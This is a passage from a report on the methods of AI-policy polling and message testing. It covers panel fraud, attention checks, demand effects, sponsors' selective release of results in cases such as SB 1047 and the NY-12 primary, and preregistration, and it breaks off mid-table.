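### What panel firms and pollsters have done

Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) argued soon after Westwood's paper that panel companies could deal with the problem. Verasight sells survey samples, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion, but it had the second-lowest rate in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, at 8.6%. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. The polling firm SSRS proposes running a small probability survey alongside an opt-in one and using machine learning to find bad respondents.

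Pew avoids opt-in samples for its own opinion polls. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* explains why fraud on its own panel would earn little. On opt-in sites, someone with five fake accounts that each completed 200 one-dollar surveys a day could earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and earns about $22.

Westwood recommends that researchers ask panel companies how often they verify members' identities and how many surveys each person may take in a day. A sponsor can ask these questions for free and publish the answers.

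### Attention checks and their costs

Attention checks are easy to add to a survey, but many of the respondents they are meant to screen out pass them. Kennedy and colleagues told respondents to choose "Silver" if they were paying attention, and 84% of the bogus respondents did so. Some honest people also fail the checks. In an experiment by YouGov, removing a line break from the question raised the chance of passing by about seven percentage points, so some people had apparently failed because of the page layout.

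Removing everyone who fails a check can also make a sample less representative. *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* found that inattention was more common among young and less educated people. But Mercer warns that many bogus respondents only claim to be young or Hispanic. Removing a fraudster who claims to be young improves the results for young people, whereas removing a real young person who was distracted loses an opinion from a group that pollsters already struggle to reach. Pollsters usually can't tell which of the two they have removed.

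In a message experiment, the attention check should come before the message, because the message can affect who fails it. Suppose a leaflet has no effect, and 60% of people support a shutdown law whether or not they read it. A fifth of the people given the leaflet find it irritating, stop paying attention and fail a check on the next page. Only 30% of them support the law. If the researcher removes them, support in the treatment group rises to 67.5%. The control group saw no leaflet, so nobody there is removed for this reason and support stays at 60%. The leaflet then appears to raise support by 7.5 points.

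A check before the message avoids this because the message can't affect who passes, but such a check won't show who skips the message. The researcher can ask about that afterwards, as long as the main result still includes everyone.

In June 2026, AIPI gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks instead of removing them. If 18% failed, the share that Pew's trap questions caught, and AIPI counted each of them as half a person, they would make up about 10% of the weighted sample. Before any other weighting, the 1,007 interviews would be about as precise as 964 equally weighted ones, while removing those people would leave 826. Down-weighting keeps more of the honest people who misread a question, but it also keeps some of the fraud. AIPI doesn't say how many people failed, what the checks were or how much it reduced their weight, so nobody else can calculate the effect.

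AIPI at least discloses that it used checks. Trippenbach and colleagues describe their fieldwork for the Seismic test in some detail, including the five panel providers, demographic quotas and weighting, but don't mention an attention check. The panel providers may have screened respondents themselves. Neither AIPI's methods note nor the Seismic account mentions any test for AI-generated answers.

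## Demand effects: when respondents guess what is wanted

Attentive respondents can also distort a message test by guessing what the researcher hopes to find and adjusting their answers to fit. Survey researchers call this a demand effect. Some people do this to be helpful. Others assume that the expected answer is correct, or worry that they won't be paid if their answer disappoints the researcher.

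Suppose Maria, the invented nurse from Ohio, reads a page about AI systems that nobody can switch off. She infers that whoever wrote it wants a law, because the page gives only one side and the sponsor's name includes the words "AI safety". Before reading the page, she had answered a question about a shutdown law and was unsure. When the question comes up again, she realises that the survey is measuring whether the page changed her mind. This time she ticks "support", partly because the page convinced her and partly because she can see which answer would please its author.

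Only Maria's wish to please is a demand effect, but it raises the result just as real persuasion does. A control group doesn't automatically separate the two. People in that group haven't read the page, so they have less idea of what the sponsor wants. Subtracting their answers from Maria's therefore leaves her wish to please in the treatment effect.

Some survey designs reveal their purpose more than others. Asking people whether a message changed their mind tells them the purpose outright. A before-and-after survey reveals it by repeating the question, and without a control group, any change people make out of politeness is counted as an effect of the message. An experiment that asks for an opinion once, after the message, reveals less because each person sees one version and doesn't know what the others saw. In MaxDiff, someone who wants to please the sponsor can't easily tell which of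 the four messages the sponsor wants to win.

### "More concerned" after three minutes

Noah Wilson wants to build a mass movement for AI safety and ran a pilot study, reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, to find out which arguments persuade people. In the study, 100 Americans each read one of four randomly assigned texts about catastrophic risk. They were then asked "Has this reading impacted your concern about catastrophic risks from AI", with loss of control and human extinction as examples. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned, 19% reported no change and 2% said they were less concerned. The whole survey, including the reading, the questions and the payment details, took three minutes on average.

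Wilson concludes that public concern is "highly tractable", meaning easy to change, and names the small sample as the main limitation. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error of about eight points around the 79% figure, but it would not show how many respondents had changed their minds.

The answer options favoured a high figure. Three of the five were degrees of "more concerned" and only one was "less concerned", so if everyone had clicked at random, 60% would have been counted as more concerned. Wilson scored the answers from −1 to 3 and reports an average shift of 1.5, but random clicking would have produced an average of 1.0. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, who probably knew which answer Wilson hoped for, since Wilson thanks friends and family for putting up with months of talk about AI risk.

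Even people with no wish to please answer questions about how their opinion changed inaccurately. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show that they often report their current opinion instead. They told respondents about a sexual harassment allegation against Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, and asked whether it made them more or less likely to support him. Among Democrats, 87% said less likely, while most Republicans reported no change. In a randomised comparison, however, the allegation lowered Republicans' support by about two points on a seven-point scale and barely affected Democrats' support, presumably because few Democrats would have supported Cornish anyway. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects four slips in the paper, none of which changes its conclusions.

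In the same way, someone who was already worried about AI may have chosen "more concerned" in Wilson's survey to say that they were concerned. When Graham and Coppock let people state their current opinion first, the share reporting any change fell by 10 percentage points. They recommend going further and asking people both what they think now and what they would have thought without the information. SurveyMonkey tried this during the pandemic. When asked directly about change, 39% of people said they had become more concerned about COVID-19 after a new variant emerged, but in the group that got the two-part question, the figure was 17%.

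Wilson's comparison between the four texts is more trustworthy, since everyone answered the same question and could guess roughly the same purpose. The average shift in concern ranged from 1.24 for a text about AI systems that take their goals too literally to 1.88 for a story about gradually losing control. With 25 people per text, chance could easily explain the difference. Wilson also misreads a Cohen's *f* of 0.228 as evidence that the texts had a "moderate impact" on concern. Cohen's *f* here measures how much the four texts differed in their effects, not how much any of them changed concern. With 100 participants, four identical texts would typically give a value of about 0.17.

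The texts may still have worked. A fifth group that read about something else and answered the same question would have shown how many people say "more concerned" whatever they read.

### The same question twice at Harvard

In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked people the same question before and after a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and calculated the change themselves, instead of asking the audience to report it. This avoids the mistake that Graham and Coppock describe, but the survey had no control group, and Soares, who co-wrote the book, helped measure the effect of his own talk. The median risk estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose by only about six points.

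Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Chance would very rarely produce this split, so the main candidate explanations are persuasion and demand effects. Kestin and Soares see two signs of persuasion. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, and newcomers moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard "a little" about the subject, 60% raised their estimate, while none of the 10 self-described experts did.

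But politeness could produce both patterns. Someone who gives the speaker the number he seems to want may also report more confidence, and a newcomer has less reason than an expert to resist a cue. Respondents also reported their prior knowledge only after the event, so people impressed by the talk may have decided in hindsight that they had known very little.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend an event with a provocative title, and that only about half of the roughly 180 people there completed both surveys. Their median risk estimate started at 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares also say that anonymous polling reduces the social pressure to report a higher risk but can't eliminate it, that the answer ranges were coarse, and that other speakers or audiences might produce a different result.

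The event probably persuaded some people, especially since Kestin spent part of it raising counterarguments, which made the wanted answer a little less obvious. But it's unclear how much of the six-point shift was persuasion and how much was politeness. The organisers could have surveyed a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half afterwards, so that nobody saw the question twice. The speaker would still have been in the room, however, and with 90 people in each half and estimates that typically vary by 28 points, the margin of error would have been about eight points, which is larger than the shift they found.

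### A more neutral question about a pause

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities repeated YouGov's question about pausing AI development but changed the wording to try to reduce demand effects. YouGov had said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had, and added a short opposing view from "other technology leaders". In its sample of 2,444 adults, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Rethink Priorities compares this with support of 58% to 61% across YouGov's polls.

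Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower support. That is plausible, but the two polls also used different panels, and not all of the effect of wording comes from respondents guessing what is wanted. People who learn that a thousand technology leaders back a proposal may reasonably take it more seriously. The opposing view may not have mattered much. When YouGov added an opposing view to its own question, support fell by one point, although that test was too small to rule out a larger effect.

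People may also hide their fear of AI to avoid seeming unhinged, which would bias results the other way. Rethink Priorities checked for this by asking respondents how many Americans they thought considered extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. Someone who hides an embarrassing opinion may still be honest about what others think. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents said they held that view themselves. The gap could reflect a small amount of concealment, or people may overestimate how worried others are. Rethink Priorities says it can't tell which.

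### Telling people the hypothesis

The most direct way to measure demand effects is to try to cause them. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2018), the political scientists Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random share of them what the researchers expected to find. If respondents like to help, the treatment effects should have been larger among those who knew the hypothesis, but on average they were not.

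One reason is that many respondents paid too little attention to help the researchers. On average, only 33% of those who received no hint could pick the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven, and many of those who were told it explicitly still got it wrong. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about whether Americans are less willing to attack a democracy. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, it made no detectable difference.

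Mummolo and Peterson also calculated a worst case. People who were good at guessing hypotheses showed slightly larger effects, though the difference could easily have been chance. If the whole difference were real and due to demand, a true effect of 18 points would appear as about 21. They conclude that demand is unlikely to matter much except in studies of very small effects, but many message tests are such studies. The average advertisement that Hewitt and colleagues studied in the 2020 presidential race moved voting intentions by 0.8 points, much less than the three points that demand would add in the worst case.

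In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2019), the economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth measured how far demand can push an answer in each direction. They used 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with another person, and about 19,000 participants. In the money task, they told one random group that they expected people to give more than usual, and another that they expected people to give less. If the unspoken cues in an ordinary study are weaker than these statements, the amount people would give without any cue lies between the two groups' averages.

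The gap between those averages was 0.13 standard deviations across the tasks. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is 50 points, so the gap would be 6.5 points, or about three points either side of the middle. This conversion is rough, because dividing money isn't the same as giving an opinion, but the result is close to Mummolo and Peterson's worst case. When the researchers instead told people they would "do us a favor" by giving more, or by giving less, the gap grew to 0.6 standard deviations, equivalent to 30 points. People evidently can change their behaviour a great deal when asked.

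Later studies mostly agree that ordinary demand effects are small. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* found no evidence of them among 2,254 participants. A 2026 review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (a different Wilson), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* tests whether a dishonest researcher could manufacture a result by asking the treatment group to respond one way and the control group the other. These requests didn't hide or reverse real effects, but in the larger online samples they sometimes produced an effect where none existed. A campaign that honestly tests a useless message on thousands of people could be misled in the same way if the message makes the wanted answer obvious.

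Repeating a question is less dangerous than researchers had feared, as long as there is a control group. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports six experiments with 13,163 Americans, which randomly varied whether people answered only after the treatment or both before and after it. If repetition had encouraged people to confirm the hypothesis, the effects would have grown. Instead they shrank by about 20%, perhaps because people try to be consistent. Among people whose answers changed, only 39% described the change correctly. The extra question also typically cut the standard error by about half, so the design is usually worth using. These findings don't validate the Harvard survey, because it had no second group to compare.

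### Does this apply to a one-sided text about AI?

These experiments dealt with subjects such as welfare, foreign aid and partisan news, on which many people already had opinions. Someone who has never thought about losing control of AI has hardly any existing opinion to give up by agreeing with a text, so a weak cue may have more effect. Mummolo and Peterson accept that some topics may be especially vulnerable. The cue is also stronger in an advocacy test. Mummolo and Peterson's respondents read a sentence or two about a hypothesis, whereas Wilson's read a whole text arguing that AI could be catastrophic. People who came to a lecture to listen were also probably more attentive than the survey-takers who couldn't remember the hypothesis.

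Still, most of the people who learned the hypothesis didn't help to confirm it, and some readers of a one-sided text will resent the pressure and answer the other way. In an anonymous online experiment with a control group, demand probably adds no more than a few points to the effect of an AI message, which could account for all of a two-point result but not a ten-point one.

The academic findings are much less reassuring for a study like Wilson's. Mummolo and Peterson found that demand effects barely change the difference between a treatment group and a control group, but Wilson had no control group. Even so, the wording of Wilson's question and its lopsided answer options probably inflated the 79% more than politeness did.

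### Making the purpose harder to guess

A researcher can give the control group a placebo, a text of similar length that shouldn't affect the opinion in question. AI Impacts did something like this with its argument about music. Both groups then read something and answer questions about AI, so any effect of doing so cancels out. But only the people who read the warning know which answer its author would like. A neutral text about AI regulation would hide the study's purpose better, though it might change opinions itself, and the test would then measure only how much more the warning changed them.

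Separating the message from the outcome question can also help. The warning could be one of several news items, and the question about a shutdown law could appear among questions on schools and taxes. Mummolo and Peterson describe researchers who hid information in a letter to the editor, or who told participants that a study was about "people and places in the news". Hiding the message this way makes the survey longer, so more people stop reading, and a false cover story deceives respondents. Adding distance alone may achieve little, since Jordan and colleagues found that the amount of material between the first and second asking of a question made almost no difference to the effects.

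A sponsor could instead ask the question again a week or two later, in a survey that seems unrelated. By then, people are less likely to connect the question with the text or to care about pleasing its author. But real persuasion fades too. If a six-point effect falls to two, the sponsor can't tell whether the other four points came from politeness or from a change of mind that didn't last, though the remaining two are better evidence of persuasion than they would have been on the day people read the text. The follow-up is also expensive. If 60% of people come back, the sponsor has to start with about 1,670 in each group to finish with 1,000.

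Behaviour is harder to fake than an opinion. A respondent who politely ticks "support" may hesitate to put a real name and email address on a petition. But a petition that appears straight after the text is a request from the sponsor, and de Quidt and colleagues found that people changed their choices with real money when researchers asked for a favour. Signatures are also likely to be rare, so a sponsor would need about 5,300 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%.

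## Which results sponsors choose to publish

A sponsor can write fair questions, recruit a good sample and measure real persuasion, and still mislead people by choosing what to publish. Suppose the group behind the invented leaflet, which warns of AI systems that nobody can switch off, commissions a 20-question survey. If the results are disappointing, it can keep the whole survey private or leave out the questions that went badly. If it publishes, it chooses which number leads the press release, and many journalists will repeat only that number. It can also hold the release until the week of a vote, when legislators are paying attention and opponents have no time to run their own survey.

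### Five honest polls and one press release

Suppose exactly half the public supports a shutdown law, and an advocacy group asks about it in five separate polls. Each has a standard error of 2.1 points, about the same as AIPI's June 2026 survey. The results are 47%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 53%. The group publishes only the 53% result and announces that a majority wants the law. An industry body with the same five results could publish only the 47% result and announce that a majority doesn't. Both announcements would mislead the public, even if every poll was conducted honestly.

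On average, the best of five such polls is 2.4 points too high. The true figure should fall outside a poll's published margin of error 5% of the time, but for the best of five polls it does so 12% of the time, and in those cases the error almost always favours the sponsor.

Differences in wording give a sponsor a wider range of results to choose from than chance does. If the five polls use different fair wordings that typically shift the result by five points, the highest of the five results will be about six points too high on average. Interviewing ten times as many people would barely reduce that error, because a larger sample reduces only the variation due to chance.

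### The Chamber's result came before its questions

The California Chamber of Commerce finished interviewing for its SB 1047 poll on 12 August 2024 and was still promoting the result just before the final floor votes at the end of the month. The American Prospect reported that Politico's California newsletter published the result before the Chamber posted the questions later that day. Until then, a legislator who read the newsletter could see that more respondents opposed the bill than supported it, but not that the question had warned them about ruinous fines for small startups.

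These facts are documented, but nobody has shown that the Chamber held the questions back because of their wording. Its staff may just have been slow to post a file. The newsletter also mentioned other polls with very different results, and the Assembly passed the bill that day anyway.

The Chamber may have left out some questions. Bold Decision's *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024) labels its five questions "key highlights", which suggests there were others. The bill's supporters also published highlights. For example, the memo from David Binder Research (2024) reports that 86% of voters called AI safety rules an important priority for California.

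Supporters timed their releases just as carefully. AIPI published its poll showing 70% support shortly before the same floor votes. Economic Security Project Action put out its national poll on 18 September, while the bill was on Governor Newsom's desk, and led with the higher of its two figures, the 80% who wanted him to sign it. Releasing a poll before a decision is reasonable, since the information is most useful then, but publishing the result before the question wording is harder to defend.

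### Did Blue Rose bury the good news?

ITIF accuses Blue Rose Research of leading its report on AI and affordability with an alarming figure: 69% of Americans think AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. ITIF says the report "buries" the more balanced finding that 44% are optimistic about AI's future development and 41% are pessimistic.

The report doesn't support this charge. Blue Rose Research put both results on the same slide (10 of 19), under a heading that begins "Americans aren't wholly anti-AI". The slide gives the 44–41 split for twelve subgroups but the 69% only for the whole sample. The summary at the front includes neither result.

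ITIF leaves out another result on the same slide. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. ITIF calls the 44–41 split "actual public sentiment", but it picked the more favourable of two similar questions, which is roughly what it accuses Blue Rose of doing.

ITIF would have had a better case against the summary slide, which reports that 57% of Americans feel unable to keep pace with a changing world. The only matching figure in the slides is the 57% who said AI was advancing too fast, which someone can believe without having trouble keeping up. If the number came from another question, Blue Rose hasn't published that question. The summary also reports that 79% worry about the government having no plan for "the displacement of entire industries in a tinderbox economy", but the question was about protecting workers from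 job losses.

Blue Rose's 57% doesn't look inflated. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that over 70% of people in a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll thought AI was advancing too quickly. Blue Rose asked in January and let people answer "not sure", which may explain some of the difference.

### Questions nobody outside can see

Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), as published by the campaign group Demand Progress, contains four questions. In one, 76% of adults said AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. The title suggests a much longer survey. Other clients probably paid for the remaining questions, since polling firms often sell space in a shared questionnaire, and in that case Demand Progress wasn't hiding its own results by leaving them out. But readers can't tell whether it bought more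 questions than it published, or what people were asked just before the questions about AI.

Two months later, Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) numbered its questions consecutively, which makes an omission easier to spot unless somebody renumbers the list. It also included a result that a group looking only for large majorities might have dropped. Likely voters split 45% to 44% when asked what worried them more about government regulation of business in general. They split 68% to 21% on the matching question about AI. The even split makes the AI result more informative because it suggests that people weren't just expressing a general view of regulation.

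Sponsors sometimes publish results that don't help them. The Institute for Family Studies, which had opposed federal preemption of state AI rules, reported that 38% of voters agreed with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman that the gains from AI-driven scientific progress would be enormous, while 18% disagreed.

A press release can be selective even when it links to the full results. In May 2026, the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, polled 866 likely voters in the California district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman. Its press release, *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026), lists six results, all bad for Obernolte, including that 43% would be less likely to support a candidate who backed weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risk. The release doesn't give the share who would be more likely to support that candidate or the share who said it would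 make no difference, so readers have to open the full results to judge whether 43% is a lot.

### Two AI super PACs in one New York primary

Sponsors opposed each other most clearly in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had written the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Leading the Future, a network of political spending groups funded by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others, had spent $1.95 million attacking him. Public First Action, which is partly funded by Anthropic, wanted him to win.

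In March, Public First and Leading the Future both gave polls to the news site Transformer. Its article *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* shows Bores narrowly ahead in Public First's poll and far behind in Leading the Future's. A rival candidate, George Conway, had also released a poll. The table compares these polls with a later independent poll from Emerson College Polling and with the result in June.

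| Sponsor or pollster | Dates (2026) | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 26–27 February | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
| Leading the Future | 22–25 February | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| Conway's campaign | 25 February–2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| Emerson College Polling | 16–17 May | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
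| Primary result | June | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% | – |

Micah Lasher won, and none of the three sponsored polls had put Lasher first. Public First's poll was closest, with Bores and Lasher as the top two, while Leading the Future's put Lasher last of the four. But about a third of voters were undecided in February and the candidates had almost four months left to campaign, so the result can't show which poll was right at the time.

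The two groups' polls differed by more than chance would explain. West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* identifies Leading the Future's pollster as Schoen Cooperman, which interviewed only 300 people. Public First's figures come from 608. Even so, the 13-point gap on Lasher is about five times the standard error. The firms must have reached different kinds of voters or asked their questions differently.

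Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026), which contains the full questionnaire and has the same figures as Public First's poll, names Bores first in the list of candidates. The order isn't alphabetical, and the document doesn't say whether it varied between respondents. Being named first may have helped Bores slightly, and a slight effect would be enough to produce his one-point lead. The margin of error on that lead is about five points, so Public First's co-founder Brad Carson had no good basis for telling Transformer that Bores was "leading the primary". The questions about news coverage of Bores, however, came after people had chosen a candidate, so they couldn't have influenced that choice.

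There is no evidence that either group ran several polls and released its favourite. Schoen Cooperman had found Bores at 9% earlier in February, so the 11% wasn't the firm's lowest figure for Bores. Conway's campaign was the least open of the three. City & State's *Heard Around Town* (2026) reported that the campaign refused to share its full breakdowns or list of questions.

The polls also couldn't show whether the advertising worked, which both groups wanted to know. After the primary, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of a seat. But Bores and Lasher both gained support, and nobody knows how the race would have gone without the attacks. The primary wasn't a vote on AI safety either. Axios' *AI money finds resistance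 on the campaign trail* notes that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

### How far campaigns' own polls lean

Elections are useful for studying selective release because polls can be checked against the votes. Silver Bulletin's *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"*, from the election analyst Nate Silver, puts the average bias of polls released by presidential campaigns at about three points in favour of their own candidate, and somewhat more in races for Congress and lower offices. 538's *How to read political polls in 2024* (2024) puts the bias at four or five points.

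A campaign could produce a bias of that size even if it conducted every interview honestly. In a two-candidate race, a candidate's best result from three polls of 1,000 people each overstates their lead by nearly three points on average. Silver Bulletin describes campaigns that poll every week and share the favorable results, or that calculate a poll's result under several assumptions about who will vote and share the one they prefer.

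Selective publication only partly explains why sponsors' polls favour them. Mitt Romney's private polls, which a reporter obtained after the 2012 presidential election, had favoured him by almost five points, even though the campaign hadn't chosen them for publication. Public polls leaned the same way that year, but less. Silver suggests that campaign staff are mostly true believers and dislike giving the boss bad news.

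Some errors are also much larger than the average. In 2014, a released poll had the Republican congressman Eric Cantor ahead by 34 points in a primary he lost by 11. In August 2026, somebody leaked two polls from Jarrett Keohokalole's campaign for Congress in Hawaii two days before the primary. They showed Keohokalole going from eight points behind to seven ahead. No independent pollster had surveyed the race, and Keohokalole lost by 21, according to Washington Monthly (2026).

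Yet a poll released for obvious tactical reasons can still be the most accurate one available. David Crowley's campaign for governor of Wisconsin published a poll that showed him nearly 20 points behind Francesca Hong. The pollster then gave respondents unspecified information about both candidates, asked again, adjusted the sample to include more older voters, and got a tie. Two independent polls showed Hong ahead by more than 20 points. Crowley won narrowly, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (2026) recounts. The campaign's poll may have come close by luck, but the independent polls weren't a reliable check on it.

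Release dates can also create an apparent trend. Angert, Burkhardt and colleagues (2022) examined 705 polls of close Senate races in 2018 and 2022. Nonpartisan pollsters dominated the last weeks of the 2018 campaign, but in 2022 most of the late polls came from partisan organisations, with almost two pro-Republican polls for every pro-Democratic one. A simple average of the polls could therefore move towards Republicans even if no voter had changed sides. Angert and colleagues note that each pollster may have chosen its dates independently, and they don't allege a conspiracy.

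### Why issue polls are harder to check

Californians never voted on SB 1047, so neither the 28% nor the 77% can be checked against a result. Support depended so much on how the question described the bill that even a perfect poll would not have found a single true figure. Election pollsters have to ask something close to what the ballot will ask, but issue pollsters can choose among dozens of reasonable questions. That leaves much more room for selection than the three to five points found in elections suggest.

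Issue pollsters also have less to fear from being wrong than campaign pollsters do. *In defense of internal polling* (Askarinam, 2024) reports that after Cantor's defeat, nearly a dozen Republican strategists told a reporter they tried to steer clients away from his pollster. If a firm reports 75% support for an AI law when a fairer question would have found 60%, its client will probably never complain, because the client wanted the higher number.

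### What full toplines can and can't reveal

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has a good defence against the charge of selective publication. Unlike the Chamber, which published nothing comparable, AIPI links its releases on SB 1047 to full toplines and cross-tabulations, so critics can find results that the headlines leave out. In July 2024, for example, its figures showed that only 44% of Republicans supported the bill, though fewer (33%) opposed it. The cross-tabulations from AIPI (2024) put support among Black respondents at 43%, with 36% not sure. Less than half the sample wanted their legislators to vote for the bill.

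AIPI can also point out that independent polls usually agree with it in direction. The Quinnipiac University Poll found more concern than excitement about AI in March 2026, and its September figures on safety rules were even higher than AIPI's. This makes it unlikely that AIPI created its majorities by hiding unfavorable polls. But polls showing 55% and 75% support also agree in direction, and a legislator might treat them very differently. Independent polls can also share a sponsor's error. In Michigan's Democratic Senate primary in August 2026, they matched the double-digit leads in polls from Abdul El-Sayed's side, and El-Sayed won by one point. Washington Monthly raises the possibility that independent pollsters had adjusted their results for fear of standing out.

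Full toplines show which questions a press release left out, but not which polls the sponsor left unpublished. If a sponsor runs four surveys and posts every question from the most favourable one, the release looks complete. In a rare visible case, Bernie Moreno's Senate campaign in Ohio released a favourable poll with a memo that revealed an earlier, weaker poll the campaign had not published. There is no sign that AIPI hides surveys, and it published the 62% from its joint poll with Dean Ball a few weeks after its own 70%. Still, outsiders can't tell how many unreleased surveys AIPI, the Chamber or anyone else has run unless the sponsor states the number.

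### Message tests that stay private

Campaigns release opinion polls selectively, but they hardly ever release message tests. A poll showing 70% support is useful only if other people see it, but if opponents learn which sentence wins votes, they can prepare a reply or borrow the idea, and the test loses much of its value. Askarinam describes private polling as a competitive advantage that campaigns don't want to share, and points out that the campaign, not the pollster, owns the data. Some sponsors may also not want to reveal which fear they found easiest to exploit.

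Even when sponsors publish a test, they usually release only a small part of the work. Blue Rose Research pooled experiments on more than 1,000 videos and plotted their effects by topic, but printed only one transcript, for the jobs guarantee with the 75% claim, so nobody outside the firm can see what was in the weakest AI videos. The complete set of advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues studied is a valuable exception, but those advertisements promoted candidates, not AI policies.

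When groups don't publish failed tests, a useless message can look proven. Suppose forty groups each test the same AI message, which has no effect. On average, one of them will find a statistically significant increase in support by chance. If only that group publishes, the public record will contain one success and no failures, and other groups may spend money on the message. Groups may also repeat tests of bad ideas because they can't see that others have already tried them.

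The public record is probably also lopsided. The Seismic Foundation and Engagious have published tests of warnings about AI, and Engagious included the lines that did poorly. Much less is public about which arguments against regulation are effective. Leading the Future, which has raised more than $100 million, has strong reason to test its advertisements carefully but little to publish the results.

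## Preregistration and peer review: advocacy tests and academic studies compared

Outsiders usually can't tell how many tests a sponsor ran before publishing one, or how many ways it analysed the answers. Preregistration helps with both. To preregister a study, researchers file a public, dated plan of its hypotheses, measures and analysis before they see the data, and anyone can later compare it with the published results.

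Suppose the group behind the invented leaflet, about AI systems that nobody can switch off, runs an experiment and finds no change in support for a shutdown law. The survey also asked about worry, trust in AI companies, donations and willingness to sign a petition. The group can look at all five outcomes among men, women, people under 40 and people over 40, which makes 20 comparisons. If the leaflet has no effect and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant is

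1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The real chance is somewhat lower because the comparisons overlap, but the group could also remove people who read quickly and run all 20 comparisons again. It might then announce that the leaflet makes women more likely to sign a petition. If a dated plan had named support for the law among all respondents as the main result, readers could see that the group had switched to a different one.

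A vague plan leaves some of this freedom. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a 2026 entry in a registry of social science experiments, names six indexes among its main outcomes, including one for "AI-Specific Regulation". The field for explaining the outcomes is blank, so the entry doesn't show which questions go into each index, though the researchers may have listed them in a separate document. A plan also protects against hindsight only if it comes before the experiment. The entry's citation is dated 18 June, two days after the listed start, but the researchers could have registered earlier than the citation suggests.

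Researchers who preregister a study can still explore their data, as long as they disclose which analyses were unplanned. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments on whether personalised, AI-generated scenarios make distant policy risks feel closer. It labels analyses added later as exploratory and lists departures from the plan. A surprising result from such an analysis is worth testing next, but it is weaker evidence than a predicted one.

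Preregistration does not fix a bad question or a poor sample. If Bold Decision had registered its SB 1047 question, which mentioned ruinous fines for small startups, the 28% support it found would have been just as misleading.

Peer review can catch some of these faults. Before a journal publishes a paper, independent experts read it and may ask for the questionnaire, object to an opt-in panel described as representative, or make the authors soften a claim. But reviewers rarely reanalyse the data, and they can't see studies that nobody submitted. They also miss errors, as the later corrections to Hewitt and colleagues' article on campaign advertisements show.

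arXiv is a website where researchers share papers, often before any journal has reviewed them. Its moderators screen submissions but don't check that the conclusions are right, so posting a paper there isn't peer review. It isn't preregistration either, because the date on the page is for the finished paper, not for a plan made before the study. Trippenbach and colleagues label their paper on the Seismic Foundation's MaxDiff test a preprint. Yet Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how*, which promotes a tool for screening messages, lists it as "the only published AI-specific audience segmentation study". A campaigner who reads "published" may assume that reviewers have approved it.

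A reviewer would probably have questioned how Trippenbach and colleagues explain their result. They give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction should fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They say the message test validates these findings, but a low ranking for three sentences can't show which of the reasons, if any, is right. They also acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved the public, and attribute this to people's memories of the Second World War. That may be true, but testing a theory that can be made to fit both success and failure requires a prediction made before the results are known.

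### Eight studies side by side

The table includes two studies not discussed earlier in this report. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested politicians' statements about AI and jobs. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a communications research group, describes how it tested ways of explaining AI and its biases. Where the table has "unknown", a plan or dataset may still exist.

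| Study | Sponsor or institution | Sample | Control group | Preregistered | Full questionnaire | Open data | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | University of Zurich | Prolific | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
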